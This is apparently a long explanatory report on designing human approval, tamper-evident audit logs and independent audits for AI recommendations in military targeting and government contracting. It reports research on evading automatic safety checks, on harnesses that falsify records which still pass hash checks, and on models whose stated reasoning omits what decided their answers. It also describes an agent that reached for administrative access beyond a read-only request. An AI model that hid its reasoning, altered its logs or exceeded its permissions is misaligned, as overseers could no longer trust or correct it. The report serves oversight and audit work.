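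The weak point is sorting requests by whether they need human approval, because this depends on accurate, current facts. A system that relied on the target database would have treated the school in Minab as an ordinary military site. When the facts needed to sort a request are missing or out of date, the request should go to a person.

Individually harmless steps can also add up to harm, as Oktenli points out. The approver should therefore see the whole plan, not just the next step. Software can bind her approval to that exact plan, but this doesn't ensure that she read it carefully.

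### Require two people

Requiring two approvals makes it harder for one careless or corrupt official to push an action through. It also doubles the review work. Reviewing 1,000 targets twice, at 30 minutes per review, takes 1,000 hours, or 42 reviewers working around the clock for a day. If the headquarters keeps the same staff and halves the time for each review, the second approval may add no protection.

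Two approvers can also rely on each other. The first may expect the second to catch mistakes, while the second sees a colleague's signature and assumes the work is sound. It helps to hide the first decision until the second person has recorded hers, and to give them different sources. For a cancelled maintenance contract, one official could check the contract record while the other telephones the hospital. This is too slow to use for every purchase, but it's a reasonable precaution before an agency cuts off a service to patients.

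### Show the approver independent evidence

A bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon.

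The verification requirement is the more useful part of the bill, but a non-AI source is not necessarily independent of the AI system. An old database entry typed by an analyst is a non-AI source, even if the AI system took its description of the building from that entry. The bill would work better if it required a recent source that the AI system had not used.

An explanation written by the AI model is not independent evidence either. DOGE's staff had a short rationale from ChatGPT for each humanities grant, and the judge still found no meaningful review. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that the most effective designs make people check a recommendation for themselves, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

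The approver could also do what the cadets did and record her own judgment before she sees the recommendation. She would look at current imagery of a building, say what she thinks it is, and then see the AI system's label. If her answer differs from the label, the target goes to someone else. This takes longer than agreeing with a label, so it suits strikes and large cancellations better than laptop orders.

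### Insert errors on purpose

Planting a command, as Anthropic did, is also a way to measure vigilance. A purchasing office could occasionally insert an order on an expired contract among the real ones and record whether the official rejects it. Airport security staff have long used a similar system, which adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags.

If an official approves 99% of recommendations, approval statistics cannot show whether the recommendations are good or she isn't reading them. Including known errors among the recommendations helps an agency tell which is true. It also gives her a reason to keep looking for errors when real ones are rare.

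Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60–79%. A headquarters that inserted ten false targets a day would need ten days to reach 100, and the extra reviews would take about five hours a day.

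The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An official who rejects an absurd price may still miss an outdated contract, and reviewers who learn to recognise the tests will do well on them without becoming more careful. Above all, the software has to block a planted action even if someone approves it. For military targets, tests would be safer in a separate copy of the system, because a false target that reached a live strike list could get people killed. Officers might then realise they were in an exercise, though, which would make the results less informative.

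### When delay costs lives

All these remedies take time, and a ship's crew may have only a minute or two to respond to an incoming missile. If the ship's defences aborted because nobody had approved them in time, the crew could die. Aborting is therefore safe only when doing nothing is safe, and the exclusions in ARI's proposal reflect this.

Oktenli also rejects slowing autonomous systems to human speed, because an enemy who did not do the same would gain the advantage. He thinks enforceable limits would help commanders use fast systems with more confidence. This is plausible where a commander can set the limits beforehand, for example by allowing a defensive system to fire only at missiles within a certain area. Such limits help less when the software proposes a new kind of target during the fighting.

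Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If they rejected 5% of the 980 correct targets in the earlier example, they would lose 49 legitimate targets while stopping 14 wrong ones. The review might lead to more deaths than it prevented if the 49 were rocket launchers about to fire, but if they were empty barracks, the commander could look again the next day. If the recommendations were to cancel contracts, the agency would keep some unneeded services a little longer because of the 49 mistaken refusals.

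For fixed targets and almost all administrative decisions, an extra half-hour rarely matters.

### Should automatic checks replace the approver?

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

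The argument for this change is strong for routine commands, because software doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the check with commands designed to get past it, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

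Other figures are less conclusive. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocks nearly everything would also catch most dangerous commands. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of automatically checked sessions. But it looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

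A government version of the check would work best where the danger is visible in the request. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check detected the mismatch. Similar software could block an order on an expired contract or a strike on a hospital on the no-strike list, probably more reliably than an official reviewing her fiftieth request.

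A request that looks normal but is based on wrong facts would be harder to catch. For example, an order to cancel a hospital's repair contract reads the same whether or not the hospital still needs the repairs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A person who reviews what an automatic check has allowed needs information that the check lacks. Anthropic's testers saw the same commands as the software and rejected only six of the 116 dangerous ones it had missed. The software alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the software and testers together would have stopped 943. An official who could call a hospital before cancelling its repair contract would have a much better chance of catching a mistake that the check had missed.

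## What must an audit log record, and how can it be trusted?

If an official calls a hospital before cancelling its repair contract but the agency keeps no record of the call, an investigator a year later can't tell her apart from a colleague who clicked "approve" without reading anything.

Records matter most when something has gone wrong and several people or programs could be at fault. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that he can't cancel. His agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent. Without linked records, he can't tell which of the three made the mistake.

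### The record of one cancellation

NIST's catalogue of security controls requires a log entry to record the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the people or systems involved. These details are enough for a login, but an entry for a recommended action could include them all and still leave an investigator not knowing why the action was taken. For example, the entry could state only that agent 12 cancelled contract 0622 in the purchasing system at 10:03.

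The table gathers what she would need, using an invented cancellation of a printer maintenance contract.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Log entries | Seven, from number 48,213 to number 48,902 |
| Request | R. Osei, facilities office, 9 November 2026, 9:40: "Find maintenance contracts we no longer need" |
| Agent and model | Agent 12, model release 4.1, settings file 88 |
| Sources the model read | Contract 0622 with amendments 1 to 3; printer inventory last updated on 3 June |
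| Exact recommendation | "End contract 0622 on 30 November. All 14 printers it covers are out of use." |
| Matched record | Contract 0622, amendment 3, $61,200 remaining; record last changed on 19 October |
| Rules and result | Rule set 7.2; allowed if a contracting officer approves |
| What the approver saw | The recommendation and a one-page contract summary (copy saved); she did not open the inventory |
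| Time on screen | 10:02:11 to 10:02:49 (38 seconds) |
| Approval | L. Marsh, contracting officer, warrant up to $250,000, for this exact request |
| Execution | The purchasing system sent termination notice 3107 at 10:03:05 |
| Outcome | The supplier confirmed on 10 November; on 16 November two offices reported that five of the printers were in use |

The cancellation was a mistake, and the log gives a good idea of how it happened. The model reported the inventory correctly, but the inventory was five months old. The approver's screen did not show the inventory's date, and she spent 38 seconds on the request. If the agency had recorded only the recommendation and the approval, people would probably have blamed the model.

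The time on screen is only an upper limit on how long the reviewer paid attention, since she may have been looking at something else. The saved copy of the screen is more useful because it shows what she could have known.

The agency must log each recommendation when the system makes it, because running the model again later may produce a different one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that randomness in the model or changes in the agent's surroundings may lead the agent to act differently on identical prompts.

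In practice, these facts are spread across several entries, written by different systems, that share an identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record. Interaction records hold prompts, answers and approvals, and action records hold what the agent did in other systems. Delegation records cover authority that one person or agent passes to another. Authorisation transition records cover each change in permissions, such as a grant or withdrawal. By replaying these changes in order, an auditor can work out what agent 12 was allowed to do at 10:03 on 9 November, even if its permissions have since changed. Ibrahim and Li likewise require an authorisation system to provide a faithful record of such events for later audit.

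### Who writes the entry, and when

If agent 12 writes its own log, it can leave things out or describe them wrongly. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that such a log is useful for monitoring but don't think a third party should have to rely on it. In their design, the system where the action takes effect records the request as it arrived. For the printer contract, that would be the purchasing system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs, holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it, and comparing agents' reports with system logs.

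The recording program could be faulty or compromised. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore allow for attestation, which is signed evidence of which software made the record and how it was configured at the time.

Timing also affects what an entry can prove. If the software logs a payment as "refused" an hour after the request, the entry is poor evidence that a check stopped the payment. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which every entry states whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. When a high-risk system moves money, changes outside data or delegates to another agent, the format requires an entry for the decision before the action and expects a second for the result. If the system crashes in between, staff can at least see from the first entry that the outcome is unknown.

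### Hashes, chains and trees

Someone with access to the log could later change 38 seconds to 380. Cryptographers have a standard way to make such changes detectable. It starts with a hash, a fingerprint of the text, which software can also use to tie an approval to one exact order. The common SHA-256 method turns any text into a 32-byte hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

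A chain of hashes protects a whole log. In Sharif's format it works like this:

1. The software puts an entry into a standard layout, so that differences in spacing or field order don't affect the result.
2. It computes the entry's hash and stores that hash inside the next entry.
3. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the first entry to the last and compares each with the stored one.

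If someone alters entry 48,213, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 48,214. They can replace the stored hash, but this changes the hash of entry 48,214, so they have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change.

An administrator who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, because an ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes in seconds. Emirdag (2026) argues in *SCITT AI Agent Execution* that independent parties should hold the evidence, since an operator can change any log it controls. The easiest way to do this is to send the latest hash to an outside party. Sparysh and Verteletskyi (2026), in *PALA-1 Audit Records*, describe publishing it to an outside service. A US agency might instead send it to its inspector general or to the Government Accountability Office. The recipient stores only 32 bytes, which reveal nothing about the contracts.

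To let an auditor check a single entry in a chain, the agency must hand over every later entry too, which could be two gigabytes for a log of about a million two-kilobyte entries. Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, calls his chain a simplified version of the logs used in Certificate Transparency, a system for exposing fraudulent website certificates. Those logs arrange the hashes in a tree.

In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each entry, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, and C's and D's together. It hashes those two results into a single hash, the root, and lodges it with the outside party. To prove that C is in the log, the agency supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, then hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and checks that the final result matches the lodged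 root.

That proof takes two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof therefore takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't have to see any of the other entries, which is useful if some are classified.

Besides storing each new root, the outside party should ask for a similar short proof that the new tree contains the whole of the old tree unchanged. Otherwise the agency could rewrite its log and lodge a new root for the false version. If the agency lodges roots daily, an administrator has up to 24 hours to alter the newest entries undetected. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest lodging records with several outside parties and checking that they agree, in case one is dishonest or hacked.

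### Missing actions and false entries

These cryptographic checks show only that nobody has changed the entries since the agency lodged the root. They can't reveal an action that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start. A log of the Minab strike might have recorded the school as a naval facility and had a valid hash, but it would still have helped investigators trace how the building became a target.

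To make the log complete, an agency can start with the enforcement point, which should log each action before taking it and should not act if it can't write the entry. Important systems can lack even basic logging, as the Army's NGC2 prototype did.

The enforcement point should also number its entries consecutively, so that a jump from 48,213 to 48,215 reveals a missing entry. Sharif's format requires an agent that resumes after a crash to add an error entry explaining the gap. When a session ends normally, the closing entry should give the total number of entries. Cutting off the end of a log leaves no gap in the numbering, so the outside party should receive the latest entry number along with the root.

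Numbering doesn't reveal an action that bypassed the enforcement point, such as a cancellation that an administrator entered directly in the database. To find such actions, the agency has to compare the log with records that someone else keeps for another purpose, which is called reconciliation. GAO did something similar when it compared DOGE's list of terminated contracts with the federal contract database.

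Matching the log to the contract database by contract number can reveal discrepancies that comparing totals would hide. Suppose the log has 412 cancellations for November and the database has 415. The totals differ by three, but staff who match the two lists might find seven discrepancies, with two cancellations only in the log and five only in the database. The two may be notices that never went out, and the five are cancellations that bypassed the log.

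Auditors should compare logged payments with the bank's or the treasury's records, and could compare logged strikes with munitions use. If the logged approvals account for 180 missiles but ships' crews report firing 183, somebody has to explain the other three launches. The crews' figures are fairly trustworthy because crews need them to order replacements, though they don't show what each missile hit.

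If an official uses a chatbot to decide on a cancellation and then enters it herself, reconciliation won't reveal the chatbot's part, because every record will match. The agency could add a question about AI to the cancellation form and compare the answers with the chatbot's usage records. This would still miss an official who used a private account.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge two problems that their design can't solve. An outside service may refuse to record what happened in its system, and all the parties may collude.

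### Do a model's stated reasons belong in the log?

The agency should keep any explanation that the approver saw, because it may have influenced her. However, research gives reason to doubt that such explanations show the real basis for a recommendation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The other explanations gave a plausible argument but left out the hint that had decided the answer.

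Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a more encouraging result the same year. When a model had to write out its reasoning to solve a hard task, it struggled to hide what it was doing from a monitor. The two findings are compatible, because a model that can answer without written steps can leave its real reasoning out of what it writes. Judging whether a printer contract looks unnecessary is easy for a current model, so Chen and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to administrative recommendations. The protection that Emmons and colleagues found will also shrink as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

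An agent's references to documents need similar caution. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warned in 2026 that an agent with access to documents may still draw on what its model learned in training, often without making this clear. If the agent cites amendment 3, a system record showing that the agent opened it is better evidence than the citation, but doesn't prove that the amendment affected the answer.

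Explanations can still be very useful to an investigator. The VA's contract tool flagged the ceiling-lift contract after "assuming" that it covered administrative support, and that wording exposed the error. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT's short rationales helped establish what DOGE had adopted without review. An explanation that conflicts with the official record is strong evidence that something went wrong, but agreement with the record is only weak evidence that the recommendation was sound.

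The log should therefore label explanations as model output and keep them separate from facts the system observed. Confidence scores, which Sharif's format allows, should carry the same label. Some AI companies provide only summaries of a model's reasoning, and the log should identify these as summaries.

### What the law requires agencies to keep

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but this rule does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) put into law a delay that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The human oversight rule in Article 14 is in the same part of the Act and should follow the same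 timetable.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act describes what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A similar list, with the date of the database entry added, would suit a system that matches recommendations to contracts or buildings.

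The amended AI Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. They must also give regulators access to the logs on a reasoned request. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use the systems, but only for logs under their control. An agency whose vendor holds the logs should therefore secure its own copies in the contract. The amendment left the Act's military exclusion in place.

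Six months is short for anything likely to end up in court, as the 13-month wait for the humanities grants ruling showed.

Several US federal rules cover record-keeping, but none was written for AI recommendations. The White House budget office's memorandum M-21-31 (2021) told agencies to keep most security logs for 12 months in searchable storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for meeting the memorandum's full requirements. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve evidence of their decisions, which probably includes a prompt that an official used to choose which grants to end. Under the National Archives' general schedule, agencies keep ordinary contract files for six years after final payment or cancellation.

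These periods end years apart. If a contract were cancelled in November 2026, the agency could delete the security logs in May 2029 but would have to keep the contract file until late 2032. An auditor arriving in 2030 would find the termination notice but not the log entries behind it. The simplest solution is to put the recommendation, the check and the approval in the contract file.

Public US defence rules are vaguer. The Defense Department's AI principles, adopted in 2020 and repeated in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. They do not list what a targeting system must record about each recommendation, though classified rules may do so. Minab is a good argument for keeping records for a long time, because an analyst's note from 2019 became important in 2026. The history of changes to a target entry should be kept at least as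 long as the entry itself.

### Secrecy, privacy and storage

A full log may contain sensitive information, such as personal data, suppliers' prices or the reasons for attacking a building. Sharif would ban raw inputs and outputs from the log and store only their hashes. This protects privacy but can defeat the purpose of the log, because an auditor can't recover a recommendation from its hash. The agency therefore has to keep the text for as long as it keeps the log, in a separate, restricted store, which Sharif permits. An auditor can then use the hash to verify that the stored text is the original.

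Hashing also hides short texts less well than Sharif suggests when he writes that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the data. If the hidden text is a four-digit contract number, a computer can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the agency keeps that number secret.

Erasing personal data from a chain breaks the link to the next entry. Sharif's format replaces the erased entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash and gives the reason for the deletion, so that the checking software accepts the break. Anyone who can create tombstones can also remove an embarrassing entry, so someone outside the office concerned should approve each one. Agencies should seldom need them, because EU data protection law makes exceptions to the right of erasure for legal obligations and official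 tasks.

Even hashes can reveal information. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registering a record with an outside service reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. If a headquarters registered every target separately, an observer could see the pace of a campaign. Registering one root hash every hour, including in quiet hours, would avoid this.

The cost of storage is a weak objection to keeping detailed logs. Suppose an agency takes a million recommended actions a year and keeps 300 kilobytes of text for each, about the length of a short book. That is 300 gigabytes, which costs about $72 a year to store at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Military imagery takes far more space, but even ten gigabytes for each of the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war would come to 130 terabytes, or about $31,000 a year at the same price. Classified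 storage costs more, but still very little compared with the missiles.

Agents' logs are hard to search. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe them as often repetitive and loosely structured, and warn that fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which of several agents caused an error. Agencies can save space and reading time by storing each contract once and referring to it by its hash.

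### Proposed standards for agents' logs

A common log format would let an auditor use the same tools at every agency, and would help when an action passes through several companies' systems. No such standard is final yet. In a February concept paper by Booth and colleagues, NIST was still asking how agents could log their actions and intentions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way.

The formal standards bodies are closest to a shared logging standard. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is an international standard that sets out common requirements and an information model for logging events, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the standard had reached the final draft stage. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the AI Act and is less advanced. It went out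 for formal comment on 28 May, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

Proposals written specifically for agents are more detailed but have less standing. At least seven appeared in 2026 as drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. They include those by Sharif, Emirdag, Stone, Sparysh and Verteletskyi, and Kühlewind and Birkholz. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for conversations with agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat this format as the main candidate for their interaction records. AGTP-LOG, an IETF draft from May, has the log's operator sign each entry with a key that the agent doesn't hold.

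Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and each version is valid for at most six months. An agency would be unwise to build a system around one now, but it could adopt the ideas the drafts share, such as having a separate component do the recording and storing hashes externally.

It would also have to add its own fields. Sharif's format has 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the type of action and the previous entry's hash. Neither those fields nor Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records include the date of the matched record, a copy of the approver's screen or the time she spent on it. Those details explained the mistake in the printer example.

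## How can an independent auditor test whether the rules were followed?

An independent auditor is a body that did not build the system, does not run or command it, and does not answer to those who did or do. It cannot test a claim like "humans remain in control of our AI", because it is unclear which actions the claim covers or what would prove it false.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says that before anyone opens the records, an organisation must settle the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, an agency might claim that every contract termination agent 12 sent in November 2026 had been individually approved beforehand by a contracting officer whose warrant covered it. To test this, the auditor would need the termination notices, the approval log and the register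 of warrants, preferably each from a different office.

Zhao allows three verdicts on the claim that every termination had a valid approval: contradicted, supported or undecidable. If the approval log is complete, one termination without an approval contradicts the claim. Supporting it takes much more work, because the auditor has to show that the list of terminations is complete and then find a valid approval for each one. If the agency has lost a day's approvals, the terminations from that day are undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

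GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) is stricter. It counts a sampled item as a deviation from the rule if the auditor cannot examine the evidence for it and finds no adequate substitute. Zhao wants to avoid accusing someone of a violation that may not have happened, while GAO wants to know whether an agency's control is reliable. An auditor could reasonably report a lost approval record as undecidable when counting violations and as a failure when judging the control.

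### Four claims and how to test them

| Claim | Evidence | Test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every executed action had a valid approval | Termination notices, payments or munitions records; the approval log | Trace each action back to its approval | What the approver understood |
| The approver held authority | Warrants, delegations and appointment dates | Compare each approval with the authority in force that day | Whether the delegation itself was lawful |
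| Permissions matched the task | Permission settings, rules, requests and decisions | Re-run the decisions; submit requests that the system should refuse | How the system treats requests nobody tried |
| The version in use was the one assessed | The assessment; version numbers in the log | Compare the model, tools, settings and rules | Whether the assessment was any good |

To test approvals, the auditor should start with outcomes and look for the approval of each one. Starting with the approval log would miss any action that nobody approved. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The mail server records the delivery, but the firm's policy requires approvals to go through a separate authorisation server, which has no record of one. The email contradicts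 the firm's claim, even though the user may well have meant to send it. The click appears only in the agent's own log, and under the policy it would not count as an approval anyway.

The approval must also have been still valid when the action took effect. In Shajari's example of an order waiting in a queue, an auditor who checked only the approval at the time of authorisation would find nothing wrong.

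Whether an official had authority to approve an action often depends on the date. If an official's warrant rose from $50,000 to $250,000 on 12 November, her approval of a $61,200 termination on 9 November was invalid. An auditor would miss this in a register that lists only current warrants. The auditor should therefore get the warrant history from the office that issues warrants, not from the purchasing system.

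Re-running the authorisation checks is the easiest test to automate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the rule that matched, the outcome, the approval status and the chain of delegation at the time of the call. The auditor also needs the contract record as it was then, and should use a separate copy of the policy engine. If she re-runs 100,000 decisions and 99,988 come out the same, the other 12 might be due to a rule change halfway through the day, a missing input or an administrator's override, and someone has to find out which. Matching results show that the software applied its rules consistently, but a lawyer still has to compare those rules with the warrants and statutes they are meant to enforce.

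The auditor can also submit requests that the system should refuse. These might include an order for 400 laptops under a permission for 40, an order on an expired contract, or a termination approved by someone who left last month. Some requests should go straight to the purchasing system, to test whether it accepts orders that bypass the policy engine. The auditor should use a test copy or a dummy supplier, so that a wrongly accepted order does no harm.

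An auditor can submit requests that the rules forbid. If the system accepts even one, it does not always enforce the rules, but 50 refusals do not prove that it would refuse other forbidden requests. The agency should not see the requests beforehand. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that in audits of AI models, a provider that knew the test data could build a model that scored over 99% on it and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published audit schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

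An auditor checking the version needs to check more than the model's name. An agency might assess an agent in March and switch off its confirmation step in April without changing the model. Zhao would compare the model, the descriptions of its tools, the approval step and the execution rules. He points out that NIST's draft documentation template from July 2026 covers only datasets and models, so an assessment that follows it may not describe the approval step. A vendor could also change a model without changing its name. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical signatures that would let auditors confirm the model they examined is the one in service.

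Interviews can uncover facts that the logs don't record. In the humanities grants case, sworn testimony established that the acting chair had not typed his signature on the termination notices. An auditor could choose ten of an official's approvals and ask what she looked at, what would have made her refuse, and whether she has ever refused. It's best to ask before showing her the log, so that the auditor can compare her account with it. She might say she always checks the inventory when the log shows that she opened it for only one of the ten approvals. Memories fade and people want to look careful, so an interview that reveals no problems is weaker evidence than one that does.

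### Why careful reading is not enough

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested, on programming tasks, whether an auditor could spot tampering by reading an agent's record closely, perhaps with an AI model's help. It studied the harness, the program that passes messages between an AI model and its tools and usually writes the record of what happened. None of the 16 agent frameworks it examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

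The researchers made one alteration to each of 115 records. One AI model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Hash chains did not help when the record was false from the start. The researchers made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14, and its hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

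Comparing the record with a ledger kept outside the harness gave much better results. On one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records. It also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

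These percentages come from software tasks and may not carry over to purchasing, but the reason for the difference should still apply. A carefully altered record may contain nothing suspicious for even the best reader to find, so an auditor with a limited budget should obtain a second record before paying for a closer reading of the first.

### How many actions to check

Some tests, such as telephoning a hospital about a cancelled contract, are too slow to run on every action, so auditors take samples. Under GAO's manual, they define beforehand what counts as a deviation and test whether the list they sample from is complete. For terminations, the auditor should draw the sample from the notices sent rather than from the approval log.

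If a share p of all actions breaks the rules, a random sample of n actions has about a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing no violations. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds no violations in 300 randomly sampled actions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 actions without a violation.

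GAO's usual samples are much smaller. If the auditor finds no deviations in 45 items, she can be 90% confident that the deviation rate is below 5%. Finding none in 58 raises the confidence to 95%. At 90% confidence, one deviation in 45 is too many, but a planned sample of 78 allows one. The manual warns against enlarging a sample after a bad result and applying the same tables. Otherwise, an auditor could keep adding items until the agency passed.

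It may be tolerable for up to 5% of invoices to lack initials, but the same limit applied to the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war would allow 650 strikes without a valid approval.

Sampling is also poor at finding rare violations. Suppose five of 100,000 actions are bad, such as fraudulent payments, and the auditor samples 300. Each bad action has a 99.7% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all five escape is 0.997⁵, or 98.5%. The auditor therefore has only about a 1.5% chance of finding at least one. To have a 95% chance, she would have to check about 45,000 actions. This is consistent with the earlier result, because five in 100,000 is a rate of 0.005%, far below 1%, and the sample of 300 would still estimate that rate correctly.

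An auditor should use software to check every action wherever the test involves comparing records. Software can establish whether an approval exists, whether it came before the action and matches it exactly, whether the warrant was large enough, and whether the contract was in force. At a millisecond per action, 100,000 checks take less than two minutes. A person spending ten minutes on each would need more than eight years.

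For tests that need judgment, selecting actions by risk is usually better than selecting them purely at random. The auditor might pick irreversible actions, amounts just under a limit, approvals given within seconds, and cases where someone dismissed a warning. Suppose these filters select 2,000 of the 100,000 actions, including four of the five bad ones. Checking a random 300 of the 2,000 would find at least one of the four about 48% of the time. Checking all 2,000 would find all four and, at ten minutes each, take one person about two months.

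When filters select the actions to examine, the results apply only to those actions. GAO's manual distinguishes targeted selection from statistical sampling in this way. Officials may also learn what the filters look for. A small random sample of the remaining actions protects against both problems. The auditor should also include actions from every agent and every version of the rules, because a faulty rule in force for one afternoon could spoil every decision made that afternoon and no others. For strikes, where one bad approval can kill people, every action should get the automatic checks, and a person should examine every action the filters select.

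### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

An agency may have good reason to keep its rules secret. For example, fraudsters would adjust their claims if it published how it chooses which payments to hold for review. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an agency could still show that it had one fixed rule and followed it.

The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. On 1 January the agency adds a long random number to the text of its rule, hashes the two together and publishes the hash, which reveals nothing about the rule. If a court orders disclosure in June, the agency hands over the rule and the random number, and the court recomputes the hash. A match proves that the agency had this exact rule on 1 January, but not that the agency used it. The agency might also refuse to disclose the rule and number, or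 have committed to nonsense, but then the court would at least know that something was wrong.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the agency used the rule. It lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend wants to prove that the colours differ without saying which ball is red. He puts the balls behind his back, secretly swaps them or not, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

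In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the agency makes separate cryptographic commitments to its rule, to the facts of a case and to its decision. It then proves that applying the rule to those facts gives that decision. An auditor can confirm, without seeing the rule or the payments, that the agency applied the same rule to 10,000 payments.

The proof is valid even if the recorded facts are wrong. An agency that recorded a $35,000 contract as worth $34 million could prove that it applied its rule correctly to the $34 million. The auditor also learns nothing about decisions for which the agency published no commitment. The proofs do not stop people from learning about a secret rule through its results, either. Suppliers who compare which payments the agency held may be able to guess the threshold.

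Researchers have built working proof systems for AI models. In ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a model's provider commits to its training data and the finished model, and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later ask for further calculations on the committed material. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a bank could prove that its credit scores came from the approved model. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls "prohibitive" compared with secure hardware. But checking a purchasing rule with ten conditions takes far less computation than generating a language model's answer, so an agency could probably prove its authorisation checks well before it could routinely prove its model's recommendations.

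### Secure hardware and cleared auditors

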